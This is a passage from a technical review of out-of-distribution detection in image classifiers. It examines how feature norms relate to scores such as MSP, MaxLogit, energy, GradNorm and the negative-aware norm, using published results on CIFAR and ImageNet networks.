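Park and colleagues came closest to measuring the norm itself, tracking the AUROC of the L1 norm over 200 epochs in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training raised the AUROC in every network that had to tell images apart. This is consistent with Müller and Hein, who think the gap owes much to strong over-training. Neither result rules out a modest late decline like the one Zhu and colleagues found, but they make it unlikely that long training erases the gap.

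Stronger weight decay should resemble the remedy if overall size were the whole problem, because in the unconstrained-features model a floor under the loss and a stronger penalty both limit the product $\omega\rho$. Zhu and colleagues tried it, with these results for the energy score on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Weight decay | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | Standard recipe | 93.7% | 92.7% | 38.3% |
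| DenseNet-101 | 0.001 | 94.3% | 90.7% | 47.4% |
| DenseNet-101 | 0.01 | 92.1% | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| DenseNet-101 | 0.1 | 88.5% | 86.8% | 65.1% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | Standard recipe | 93.9% | 87.7% | 58.5% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | 0.001 | 93.9% | 89.3% | 51.0% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | 0.01 | 93.2% | 89.8% | 50.2% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | 0.1 | 89.9% | 87.0% | 63.5% |

The strongest setting hurt both networks. Moderate settings hurt the DenseNet and helped the Wide ResNet, so no single setting can be recommended even for two convolutional networks on the same data. The remedy reached an FPR95 of 33.7% on the DenseNet and 40.4% on the Wide ResNet, better than any weight decay setting, which suggests that it does more than limit the size of the logits. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary over repeated runs. Their tables also give different accuracies for the Wide ResNet at 0.001,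 93.9% in one and 94.9% in another.

Stopping the DenseNet's training at the epoch with the best accuracy hardly changed its FPR95, which was then 37.8%. Accuracy was still rising when detection began to decline, so there was no obvious way to tell from the familiar data alone when to stop.

### Does a more accurate classifier have a larger gap?

Vaze and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown classes. They trained the small network with three methods on the standard open-set benchmarks, with five random divisions into known and unknown classes for each.

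That figure mixes datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from new digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard on both counts, and this alone would produce a high correlation. A better test holds the data fixed. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes, Vaze and colleagues improved the training recipe step by step:

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
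| 100 epochs, simple cropping | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, with stronger image alterations | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs, with learning-rate restarts | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| With warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

When all the intermediate steps and an ensemble of five networks are included, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.93, but the two don't rise in proportion. Going from 100 to 200 epochs with the smoother schedule added 13 points of accuracy and 5 points of AUROC. Warm-up and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than 100% confidence in the correct class, together added less than 2 points of accuracy and almost 5 of AUROC.

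On ImageNet, they tested already trained models from several families on 1,000 new classes far from the training classes and 1,000 close to them. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the far ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 for both. The transformer ViT didn't follow the trend, but its pretraining data had included the supposedly unseen classes.

Vaze and colleagues base their theoretical justification on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. With unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy gives a perfectly calibrated classifier. They expect more accurate networks to be closer to perfect calibration and so less confident when they don't know the answer. But calibration only describes confidence on inputs from the training distribution, so a perfectly calibrated classifier of cats and dogs could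 still be 99% confident that a toaster is a cat.

Their own experiments also include pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy but unequal detection performance. On a benchmark of bird species, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy had 86.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 88.3% on the easier unknown species. One trained with a rival method had 85.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 83.5%.

The benefit of long training on Tiny ImageNet is compatible with the mid-training peak. Zhu and colleagues point out that the link between accuracy and detection comes from comparing different models, while they found the peak by comparing stages of one model. They also compare a DenseNet with a Wide ResNet, and the DenseNet is better on both accuracy and detection. This is a poor test of the link because the accuracies differ by only 0.15 points, within the spread over repeated runs, while the AUROCs differ by 4.4.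 Vaze and colleagues also used strong image alterations, which probably make individual training images harder to memorise.

More recent evidence supports a link between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection across models, but the effect can be small. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared several kinds of uncertainty estimate with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Among the methods that use the classifier's own output, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 95.3%, while the average AUROC over three unfamiliar sets rose only from 85.8% to 88.3%. The effect can look much larger across papers. Ray's plain ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 87.1% and an AUROC of 85.9% for MSP on SVHN, while Park and colleagues, with the same architecture and datasets, had 94.5% and 96.9%. Their training recipes also differed in other ways, including the cosine output that Park and colleagues used, so the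 difference in AUROC can't be attributed to accuracy alone.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that high accuracy did not ensure good out-of-distribution detection. They trained classifiers on eight datasets that each come from one visual domain, such as satellite images or tissue slides. The FPR95 could exceed 50% even for images from an entirely different domain. Adding a training loss lowered the FPR95 of three distance-based scores by 11 to 13 points on average in a ResNet-50, with accuracy the same or slightly better. The networks already classified well but lacked features that respond to a change of domain, which accuracy on the known classes doesn't test for.

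The accuracy link is only indirect evidence about the norm. Vaze and colleagues measured norms in their small CIFAR-10 network, where the norm worked very well as a detection score, but not across the models whose accuracies they compared. Their suggestion that stronger classifiers push familiar features further from the origin is therefore an extrapolation from one network, and it needs care because norms have no common unit across networks.

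### Does neural collapse help or hurt?

Longer training, weight decay and rising accuracy tend to bring a network closer to neural collapse, so the degree of collapse might explain how all three affect the norm gap. But researchers disagree about whether collapse helps out-of-distribution detection.

Ray tested this with CenterLoss, an extra penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. The detector used features from two layers of a ResNet-18 and combined three cues in a small trained network: the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax output. CenterLoss made the classes more compact, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5, and detection got worse:

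| Variant | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 93.4% | 91.6% | 89.6% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Without CenterLoss | 93.1% | 93.7% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 94.8% |

Ray calls the damage significant, but the variant without CenterLoss was run only once. That run beat all five runs with CenterLoss, which had a mean of 93.4%, a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a maximum of 94.5%. This suggests that CenterLoss does some damage, but the difference could still be luck.

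The CIFAR-100 column is better evidence than the average, because the small network that combines the cues was trained on SVHN images and noise, two of the three test types. The five runs with CenterLoss averaged 89.3% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so 90.8% is well outside their range. Another result calls for caution, however, because the paper describes a decline in average AUROC when Ray left SVHN out of that training, but its figures show a slight rise, from 93.66% to 93.77%.

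Ray proposes that tight classes leave less room between them for unfamiliar images and make the Mahalanobis distance unreliable. The first idea fits poorly with the measured ratio, which indicates that the gaps between classes grew relative to their width. The Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance of familiar features in that direction, and Ray adds 0.00001 to every variance for stability. To illustrate the second idea, suppose an unfamiliar image deviates by 0.01 in a direction where the familiar variance is 0.0000001. This deviation would add 1,000 to the score without the constant, but only about 10 with it. As classes tighten, more directions lose influence in this way.

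Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They split each feature vector into the part inside the subspace that separates the classes and the part perpendicular to it. When all training images come from one domain, features that identify the domain carry no information about the class, so cross-entropy gives the network no gradient to preserve them. In six of the eight collections, the effective rank of the features (roughly, how many directions carry substantial variance) was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, so almost all the variation was in the class subspace.

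They prove that distance scores, MSP and energy all become insensitive to unfamiliar images if, for both familiar and unfamiliar images, the part of the features at right angles to the subspace is small and the parts inside it are similarly distributed. Their additional loss trains the network to imitate a broadly pretrained one, which restored some of the lost directions and raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 runs. Fine-tuning a broadly pretrained network on one domain lowered its effective rank epoch by epoch, and its FPR95 tended to rise, so this is another case where more training hurt detection.

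Unlike Ray, Yang and colleagues did measure something close to a norm. In the six most collapsed collections, unfamiliar images had on average a *longer* part at right angles to the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 runs. This doesn't settle which group has the longer whole vector, because by Pythagoras

$$\|h\|^2 = \|h_{\text{class}}\|^2 + \|h_{\perp}\|^2.$$

Suppose a familiar image's feature vector has length 6 inside the class subspace and 0.1 outside it, while an unfamiliar image's has length 3 inside and 0.5 outside. The unfamiliar vector has five times as much length outside the subspace but is only about half as long overall. If its part inside the subspace also had length 6, it would be slightly longer than the familiar vector, and the norm gap would disappear. Their theorems assume this second case, so where the theorems apply, collapse leaves little difference in feature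 norm between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Ray's scores, by contrast, can depend on the feature norm only through the softmax entropy, because Ray divides every feature vector by its norm before computing distances and cosines. Even if it were well established that CenterLoss hurts this detector, that would be little evidence about the norm gap. CenterLoss might widen the gap while damaging the Mahalanobis distance.

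The two papers also describe an earlier study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus differently. Ray cites it as showing that L2 normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its norm, brings on collapse early and improves detection. Yang and colleagues cite it as finding that features close to collapse harm detection and that normalisation partly repairs the damage. The title that Haas, Yolland and Rabus chose connects both collapse and L2 normalisation with better detection, which fits Ray's description better.

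Normalisation inside the network could plausibly speed up collapse, because the network can no longer lower the loss simply by lengthening feature vectors. In the three-class example, increasing the length from 1 to 5 cuts the loss of a correctly classified image with cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2 from 0.62 to 0.04, with no change in direction. If normalisation holds the length at 1, the network has to turn the vector towards its class or enlarge the class weights. Turning it to the ideal cosines of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 lowers the loss to 0.37, and the same direction is best for every image in the class.

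Normalising the features is a different route to collapse from CenterLoss, which adds a pull towards the class centre and lets the network lengthen its features. Normalisation also removes the balance that sets the training norm. When the loss depends only on the direction of $h$, its gradient is at right angles to $h$, as in the self-supervised networks of Draganov and colleagues. The loss therefore does not oppose a penalty that shortens the features. The length before normalisation then depends on step size, weight decay and the weights that images share, and some detectors use this length as their score.

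## How much of the usual confidence scores is feature norm?

A detector that scores inputs by their feature norm competes with MSP, MaxLogit and energy, which use only the logits. But the norm is already inside every logit, which with its bias is

$$z_c = \|h\| \, \|w_c\| \cos\theta_c + b_c.$$

Only the feature norm and the cosine depend on the input. The weight norm $\|w_c\|$ and the bias $b_c$ are fixed for each class, but they still affect comparisons between inputs, because an input assigned to a class with a long weight vector or a large bias gets a higher top logit. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) identifies this as a problem for logit scores, and notes that unfamiliar inputs can also score high because they have large feature norms. Its detector drops both norms and the bias, and scores each input by the largest cosine between its feature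 vector and a class mean.

### What lengthening a feature vector does to each score

Multiply a feature vector by $s > 0$ without turning it, and leave out the biases. Every logit $z_k$ becomes $s z_k$, and the three scores respond as follows:

- MaxLogit becomes $s z_{\max}$, so it grows in proportion to the norm. (If every cosine were negative it would fall, but this can't happen when the weight vectors add up to zero, as they do under neural collapse.)
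- Energy becomes $\log\sum_k e^{s z_k}$, which always lies between $s z_{\max}$ and $s z_{\max} + \log C$ for $C$ classes. It starts at $\log C$ and approaches MaxLogit as the vector gets longer.
- MSP becomes $1/\big(1+\sum_{k\neq\max} e^{-s(z_{\max}-z_k)}\big)$. It can only rise, and it levels off near 1.

In the earlier example with cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2, doubling the norm from 5 to 10 doubles MaxLogit from 4 to 8 and nearly doubles energy, from 4.04 to 8.00. MSP rises only from 0.96 to 0.999.

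Levelling off doesn't hurt MSP by itself, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and 0.999 still ranks above 0.96. MSP and MaxLogit always rank inputs that point in the same direction in the same order, so their rankings can differ only between inputs that point in different directions.

Both MSP and MaxLogit contain the feature norm, although van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, class MaxLogit as "magnitude-aware" and MSP as not. When the feature vector is long, MSP ranks inputs roughly by the gap between the top two logits, because the runner-up contributes more to the softmax sum than all the classes below it. If the class weights are equally long, that gap is the norm times the difference between two cosines, whereas MaxLogit is the norm times the top cosine alone.

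### What the softmax throws away

If you add the same number to every logit, the softmax probabilities don't change. MSP therefore ignores whatever all the logits have in common, while MaxLogit and energy include it. Here are three invented inputs for three classes whose unit weight vectors are 120 degrees apart:

| Input | Logits | MaxLogit | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: norm 4, pointing straight at class 1 | 4, −2, −2 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.995 |
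| B: norm 10, halfway between classes 1 and 2 | 5, 5, −10 | 5 | 5.69 | 0.50 |
| C: like A, with 3 added to every logit | 7, 1, 1 | 7 | 7.00 | 0.995 |

MSP gives A and C the same score. The feature vector can add a shared amount like this to every logit only if the weight vectors don't average to zero, and the amount then grows with the norm too.

MSP and MaxLogit also rank A and B in opposite orders, and either order can be right. If B is a familiar photograph of a dog that could be one of two similar breeds, MSP gives it a low score because the breed is ambiguous, even though the input isn't novel. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed MaxLogit for large datasets because similar and overlapping classes are a problem for MSP, whereas raw logits aren't normalised across classes. But if B is an animal from a new class that shares features with two known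 ones, MSP's low score is right, and MaxLogit wrongly gives B a high score because its vector is long.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) argues for keeping the shared part with the identity

$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{MaxLogit} - \text{energy}.$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a higher energy, so subtracting the energy from the top logit cancels some of the difference needed for detection. In the paper's example, a familiar image and a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but clearly different energies. This argument assumes that familiar inputs have higher logits. In a network where the overall level of the logits is misleading, the subtraction would remove an error.

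### GradNorm is the norm times a softmax term

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm, a score that appears to use a different kind of information. They compute the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the $C$ classes and the network's output $p$, then take its gradient with respect to the final layer's weights. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

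The gradient has a simple form. The derivative of the divergence with respect to logit $c$ is $p_c - 1/C$, and the derivative of logit $c$ with respect to its $i$-th weight is the feature $h_i$. Each entry of the gradient is therefore $h_i(p_c - 1/C)$, and the sum factors:

$$\sum_{i,c} |h_i|\,\Big|p_c - \frac1C\Big| = \|h\|_1 \sum_c \Big|p_c - \frac1C\Big|.$$

GradNorm is the L1 feature norm times a measure of how far the softmax output is from uniform, and the feature norm affects both factors. Suppose the vector of norm 5 in the three-class example has an L1 norm of 7. Its softmax term is 1.26 and its score is 8.8. Shortening the vector to norm 1 reduces the L1 norm to 1.4, the softmax term to 0.41 and the score to 0.57, so a 5-fold reduction in norm lowers the score about 15-fold. For very confident predictions, the softmax term is close to its maximum of $2(1-1/C)$, so the score ranks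 inputs almost entirely by their L1 norm.

Huang, Geng and Li measured each factor separately on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar images | L1 norm alone | Softmax term alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 74.3% | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 78.7% | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| Places (scenes) | 72.8% | 79.0% | 84.8% |
| Textures | 72.8% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
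| Average | 74.7% | 81.7% | 86.3% |

The norm is the weaker factor on all four datasets, but multiplying by it helps on each. Energy averaged 82.7% on the same network.

The gradient adds nothing for the final layer, because the factorisation is exact and a detector can get the same score without computing a gradient. Gradients over all the weights could add something, because their norm doesn't factor this way. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 89.2% with gradients over all weights and 90.6% with the final layer only, while the softmax term alone, without the gradient or the feature norm, had 93.5%. The ResNetv2-101 also did worse with gradients over all weights, at 81.1%.

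Igoe and colleagues then multiplied the L1 norm by other output scores. On the ResNetv2-101, the norm times energy averaged 87.9% and beat GradNorm on all four unfamiliar datasets. On the small datasets, multiplying the softmax term by the norm lowered the AUROC in five of the six pairings. The exception was CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the AUROC rose from 94.8% to 99.5%. Much of the evidence that unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors comes from pairings of this sort. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the output is enough when the classification task is easy and that the features are also needed when it is harder, but the two settings differ in architecture and image size as well as difficulty.

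### Splitting MaxLogit into its cosine and its norm

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separated MaxLogit into cosine similarity and feature norm. They assumed equal weight norms, as under neural collapse, and left out the biases, so MaxLogit is the largest cosine times the feature norm. They trained a Wide ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-100 in six ways and averaged the AUROC over six far-OOD datasets.

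Half of the networks had an ordinary linear final layer. The others had a cosine classifier, whose training logits are 40 times the cosine, so training can't lower the loss by lengthening feature vectors. Networks of each kind were trained with cross-entropy, focal loss (which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently), or cross-entropy plus CenterLoss.

| Final layer and loss | MSP | MaxLogit | Cosine alone | Norm alone |
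|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 76.2% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 56.9% |
| Linear, focal | 82.1% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| Linear, CenterLoss | 74.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 64.9% |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Cosine, focal | 82.4% | 83.4% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Cosine, CenterLoss | 89.6% | 89.6% | 77.4% | 89.9% |

With ordinary training, the norm is hardly better than chance, and nearly all of MaxLogit's performance comes from the cosine. Zhang and Xiang conclude that the norm lowers MaxLogit's performance. That is fair for the linear classifiers, although the difference is only about a point. Across the table, the norm's AUROC ranges from 44% to 90% with the same architecture and training images. Accuracy on the known classes can't explain this range, since it stays between 75.4% and 77.5%.

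With the cosine classifier, CenterLoss raised the norm's AUROC by more than 13 points and lowered the cosine's by almost 7. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC also fell, from 88.4% to 83.2%. The norm's improvement may help explain Ray's finding that CenterLoss hurt a detector that first divides every feature vector by its norm, since that division removes the part that CenterLoss improved here. Zhang and Xiang suggest that tighter classes give familiar images more similar norms, which makes an unusual norm easier to spot.

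MaxLogit's advantage over MSP has been attributed to the softmax removing information about the norm. If so, the advantage should be largest where the norm separates best. But in the table, MaxLogit leads by 4.8 points where the norm alone scores 56.9%, and has no advantage where the norm alone scores 89.9%. The shared level of the logits and the closeness of the runner-up class must also matter.

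Their detector puts the cosine and the norm on a common scale and adds them instead of multiplying them. It sets the cosine's weight using images of random noise. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC was 82.3%, half a point higher than the cosine alone. The gain was similarly small for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 87.3% against 86.6% for MaxLogit. Retraining raised the AUROC much more, to 93.2%, but it took twice as much training because it used two ResNet-50s with cosine classifiers, one supplying the cosine and the other the norm.

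### Newer networks

Comparisons from 2025 cover larger networks, but they test whole scores, so they say only indirectly how much the norm contributes. Ling, Chang and colleagues, in *CADRef*, ran the three scores on seven ImageNet classifiers and averaged the AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets:

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.1% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| RegNetX-8GF | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
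| DenseNet-201 | 77.8% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.3% | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| Swin-B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 63.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.2% | 68.8% | 52.9% |
| MaxViT-T | 80.4% | 77.2% | 73.0% |

In the lower four networks, the scores that include the level of the logits do worse than MSP, and energy on ConvNeXt-B is close to chance. The information that separates familiar from unfamiliar images in these networks must lie in the gaps between logits. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so the transformer architecture can't be the whole cause.

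Training may matter more than architecture. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) used the same six unfamiliar datasets with a different collection of pretrained networks. MSP did slightly better than MaxLogit (75.7% against 74.8%) on their ResNet-50d, a slightly modified ResNet-50, whereas MaxLogit led by more than 5 points on Ling and colleagues' ResNet-50. The two scores were nearly tied on Shijo and colleagues' Swin transformer.

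Shijo and colleagues trace the differences to the other logits. Energy adds them to the top logit, and MSP subtracts them from it. Measured by FPR95, subtracting them worked best on the ResNet-50d, adding them on MobileNetV3, and ignoring them on the Swin transformer.

The ranking can also depend on the metric. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a classifier built on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. MSP had the better average AUROC (87.3% against 84.7% for MaxLogit), but MaxLogit had the better FPR95 (46.2% against 48.1%).

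### When does the norm add anything?

The logits depend only on the part of the feature vector in the directions spanned by the class weights. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot that all logit scores share. A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 512 features and ten weight vectors, so at least 502 directions have no effect on any logit. The norm contains information about those directions that no logit score can have. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet has 768 features and 1,000 classes. If its weights span all 768 directions, the full set of logits determines the feature vector, including its length. The norm can then add information to MaxLogit, which uses only the largest of the 1,000 logits, but not to the full set.

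The extra information in the norm can still be misleading. In the neural collapse example, MSP correctly flags the vector (0, 0, 0, 9) as out-of-distribution, and adding the norm would undo that.

A norm can improve a logit score only if the two make mistakes on different images. They do on the ResNetv2-101, where combining a softmax term with a norm that has an AUROC of 74.7% raised the term's AUROC from 81.7% to 86.3%. The CIFAR-100 network with a cosine classifier and CenterLoss doesn't meet this condition. Its norm alone reaches 89.9%, MaxLogit reaches 89.6%, and Zhang and Xiang's weighted sum of norm and cosine also reaches 89.9%. With focal loss and the same cosine classifier, the norm was useful on its own at 69.9%, but multiplying the cosine by it to get MaxLogit lowered the AUROC from 90.9% to 83.4%.

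## How well do detectors that score by feature norm work?

Used alone as a detector, the plain feature norm works for some networks and fails for others. In the networks of Park and colleagues, the L1 norm had an AUROC of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 43.0% on CIFAR-10, but an AUROC of 58.0% and an FPR95 of 95.2% on ImageNet. Random scores would have an FPR95 of 95%, so at that threshold the norm did no better than chance on ImageNet.

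The two networks differ in more than their training images. The ResNet-50 was trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which gives images of the same class similar feature vectors, and Park and colleagues added the classification layer afterwards without changing the rest of the network. The 58.0% therefore wasn't measured on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and the norm did better on Huang, Geng and Li's ResNetv2-101. But the norm can also fail on small images, as it did in Zhang and Xiang's ordinary CIFAR-100 network.

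### The negative-aware norm

Park and colleagues attribute the failure to information that ReLU removes. For familiar images, training lowers $S_-$, the activation of the units that count against the class. But ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so once $S_-$ is near zero, the norm can't reflect how many units the network has switched off.

Their remedy is to count those units. Let $\|h\|_0$ be the number of entries of $h$ above zero. The negative-aware norm is

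$$\|h\|_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\|h\|_1}{\|h\|_0}.$$

Dividing the L1 norm of ReLU features by the number of active units gives the average activation of those units. The vectors (3, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 4, but the first has two active units and scores 2, while the second has four and scores 1. Under this score, an input that activates a few units strongly counts as more familiar than one that activates many units weakly.

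The formula is a heuristic, because the hidden-classifier theorem doesn't imply that one should divide by the count. It also has some odd consequences:

- The vector (3, 0, 0, 0) is shorter than (3, 0, 1, 0) but scores 3 instead of 2.
- The vector (3, 0.01, 1, 0.01) is almost identical to (3, 0, 1, 0), but it has four active units and scores about 1.

The score therefore relies on the network producing exact zeros, as ReLU does.

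Dividing the feature norm by the number of active units raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 58.0% to 92.3% and cut the FPR95 from 95.2% to 31.6%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 92.4% to 94.9% and cut the FPR95 from 43.0% to 30.1%. Nearly all the separation on ImageNet therefore comes from how many units are active, so the good result there is little evidence that unfamiliar images have short feature vectors. The ablation didn't test the count alone, so it doesn't show whether the norm adds anything to the count.

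Park and colleagues also varied the width of the last hidden layer in the CIFAR-10 network from 8 to 4,096 units. The negative-aware norm tended to improve with width and was fairly stable unless the layer was very narrow, whereas the plain norm depended more on width.

### Results on ImageNet, with and without labels

Three of the competing detectors on ImageNet use distances. KNN measures the distance to a near neighbour among the training features. SSD measures the Mahalanobis distance to clusters of training features, which it finds without labels. ViM combines energy with the distance of a feature vector from the main directions of the training features. All scores in this comparison use the same ResNet-50:

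| Score | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 86.9% | 50.1% |
| Energy | 96.2% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 39.6% |
| KNN | 94.2% | 87.8% | 84.9% | 94.2% | 90.3% | 44.4% |
| SSD | 94.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% | 91.0% | 42.9% |
| ViM | 95.5% | 89.9% | 87.1% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 37.0% |
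| Negative-aware norm | 96.9% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 88.1% | 92.3% | 31.6% |

The negative-aware norm has the best average and is best on three of the four datasets. On textures, it does slightly worse than energy and worse than the distance scores, with an FPR95 of 43.5% compared with 11.6% for SSD. Park and colleagues explain that their score is a form of classifier confidence, which can be high for images far from the training data.

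The average also depends on the choice of test sets. Two of them contain scenes, where the negative-aware norm has its largest lead. If plants and animals, scenes, and textures get equal weight, ViM has the better AUROC (93.1% against 92.4%), and the negative-aware norm keeps only a small lead in FPR95 (30.9% against 31.7%).

Because the negative-aware norm does not use class scores, it also works for networks trained without labels. On a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled ImageNet images, its average AUROC was 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for KNN and 77.2% for SSD. KNN was again better on textures, at 92.0% compared with 87.6% for the norm. On a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, KNN averaged 93.3% and the norm 92.5%.

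In another test without labels, Park and colleagues trained networks on images of a single class and treated the other classes as unfamiliar. The average AUROC was 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 88.2% on the broad classes of CIFAR-100. The full CSI detector of Tack and colleagues reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10, but it needs more complicated training and a stored set of training features.

### Combining the norm with distances and angles

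Distance scores do well on textures and the negative-aware norm does well on scenes, so a combination might do well on both. Park and colleagues divide the distance by the negative-aware norm and treat inputs with high scores as unfamiliar. Suppose a familiar image and a texture both have a negative-aware norm of 2, but their distances from the training features are 1 and 4, respectively. The norm alone can't separate them, but their combined scores are 0.5 and 2.

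| Detector on ImageNet | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-aware norm | 92.3% | 31.6% |
| With KNN | 93.0% | 29.3% |
| With SSD | 93.4% | 27.5% |
| With ReAct | 93.9% | 29.2% |
| With ReAct and SSD | 94.6% | 24.6% |

ReAct limits unusually large activations before the detector computes its score, which stops a few extreme units from making an unfamiliar image look familiar. It gave the largest single gain in AUROC. Adding SSD made the detector only slightly more complex, since SSD also needs no labels and requires only statistics of the training features.

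Liu and Qin add the L1 norm to an alignment term instead, which depends on an angle measured from the global mean. The earlier neural collapse example, with the mean of class 1 at (6, 0, 0, 0) and the global mean at (2, 2, 2, 0), shows what the norm term can contribute:

| Feature vector | Cosine with the weight vector of class 1 | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
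| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.82 | 3 | 3 |
| (2.4, 1.8, 1.8, 0) | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0, 0, 9) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The norm term helps with the second vector because its cosine is still high but its norm is only half that of the class mean. The alignment already falls somewhat, because shortening $h$ also changes the direction of the vector from the global mean to $h$.

The third vector lies a tenth of the way from the global mean to the mean of class 1, where the network's confidence is low. Its alignment is perfect and its L1 norm equals that of the class mean, so neither term marks it as unfamiliar, although the L2 norm would. For the last vector, the alignment term correctly gives a low score, but the norm term counteracts it.

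This example is idealised, and real classes overlap. How much a norm term helps depends on how well the norm separates familiar from unfamiliar images in the network being used.

### Removing length from the training loss

Müller and Hein suggest that detectors such as the negative-aware norm might need special training schemes. One option is to train with a loss that does not depend on the length of the logits or features, then use the raw length for detection.

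One argument is that feature norm can become more informative when the training loss ignores length, even though such a loss does not directly encourage this. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards longer logit vectors, which the network can produce by enlarging weights that all images share. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained a Wide ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 and found that the average logit norm grew during training for unfamiliar SVHN images as well as for CIFAR-10 images. If the loss depends only on direction, enlarging the shared weights no longer helps, so training is less likely to lengthen the vectors of unfamiliar images. Familiar images can keep some length because they contain the features that the network had to learn.

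Their loss, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector $z$ by its norm and by a constant $\tau$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|)}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class. With their $\tau$ of 0.04, every logit vector has length 25 inside the loss. A small $\tau$ matters because the loss can't go below $\log(1+(C-1)e^{-2/\tau})$. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, this floor is 0.80 even for a perfect prediction, but with $\tau = 0.04$ it is practically zero.

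For detection, Wei and colleagues return to the raw logits. The control in their experiment is a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logit norm:

| Training loss | Average logit norm, CIFAR-10 | Average logit norm, SVHN | FPR95 of MSP, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

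The penalty shortened all logit vectors but left the norms of familiar and unfamiliar images almost the same. Detection got worse, so shortening the logits is not enough to improve it. With LogitNorm, familiar images had logits three times as long as those of SVHN images, while accuracy stayed at 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues measured logit norms and did not use the feature norm as a score. The closest score they tested was GradNorm, which equals the L1 feature norm times a softmax term. LogitNorm raised GradNorm's AUROC from 72.3% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 81.4% on CIFAR-100. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) also improved as a score, so part of GradNorm's gain could come from its softmax term.

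### Normalising the features instead

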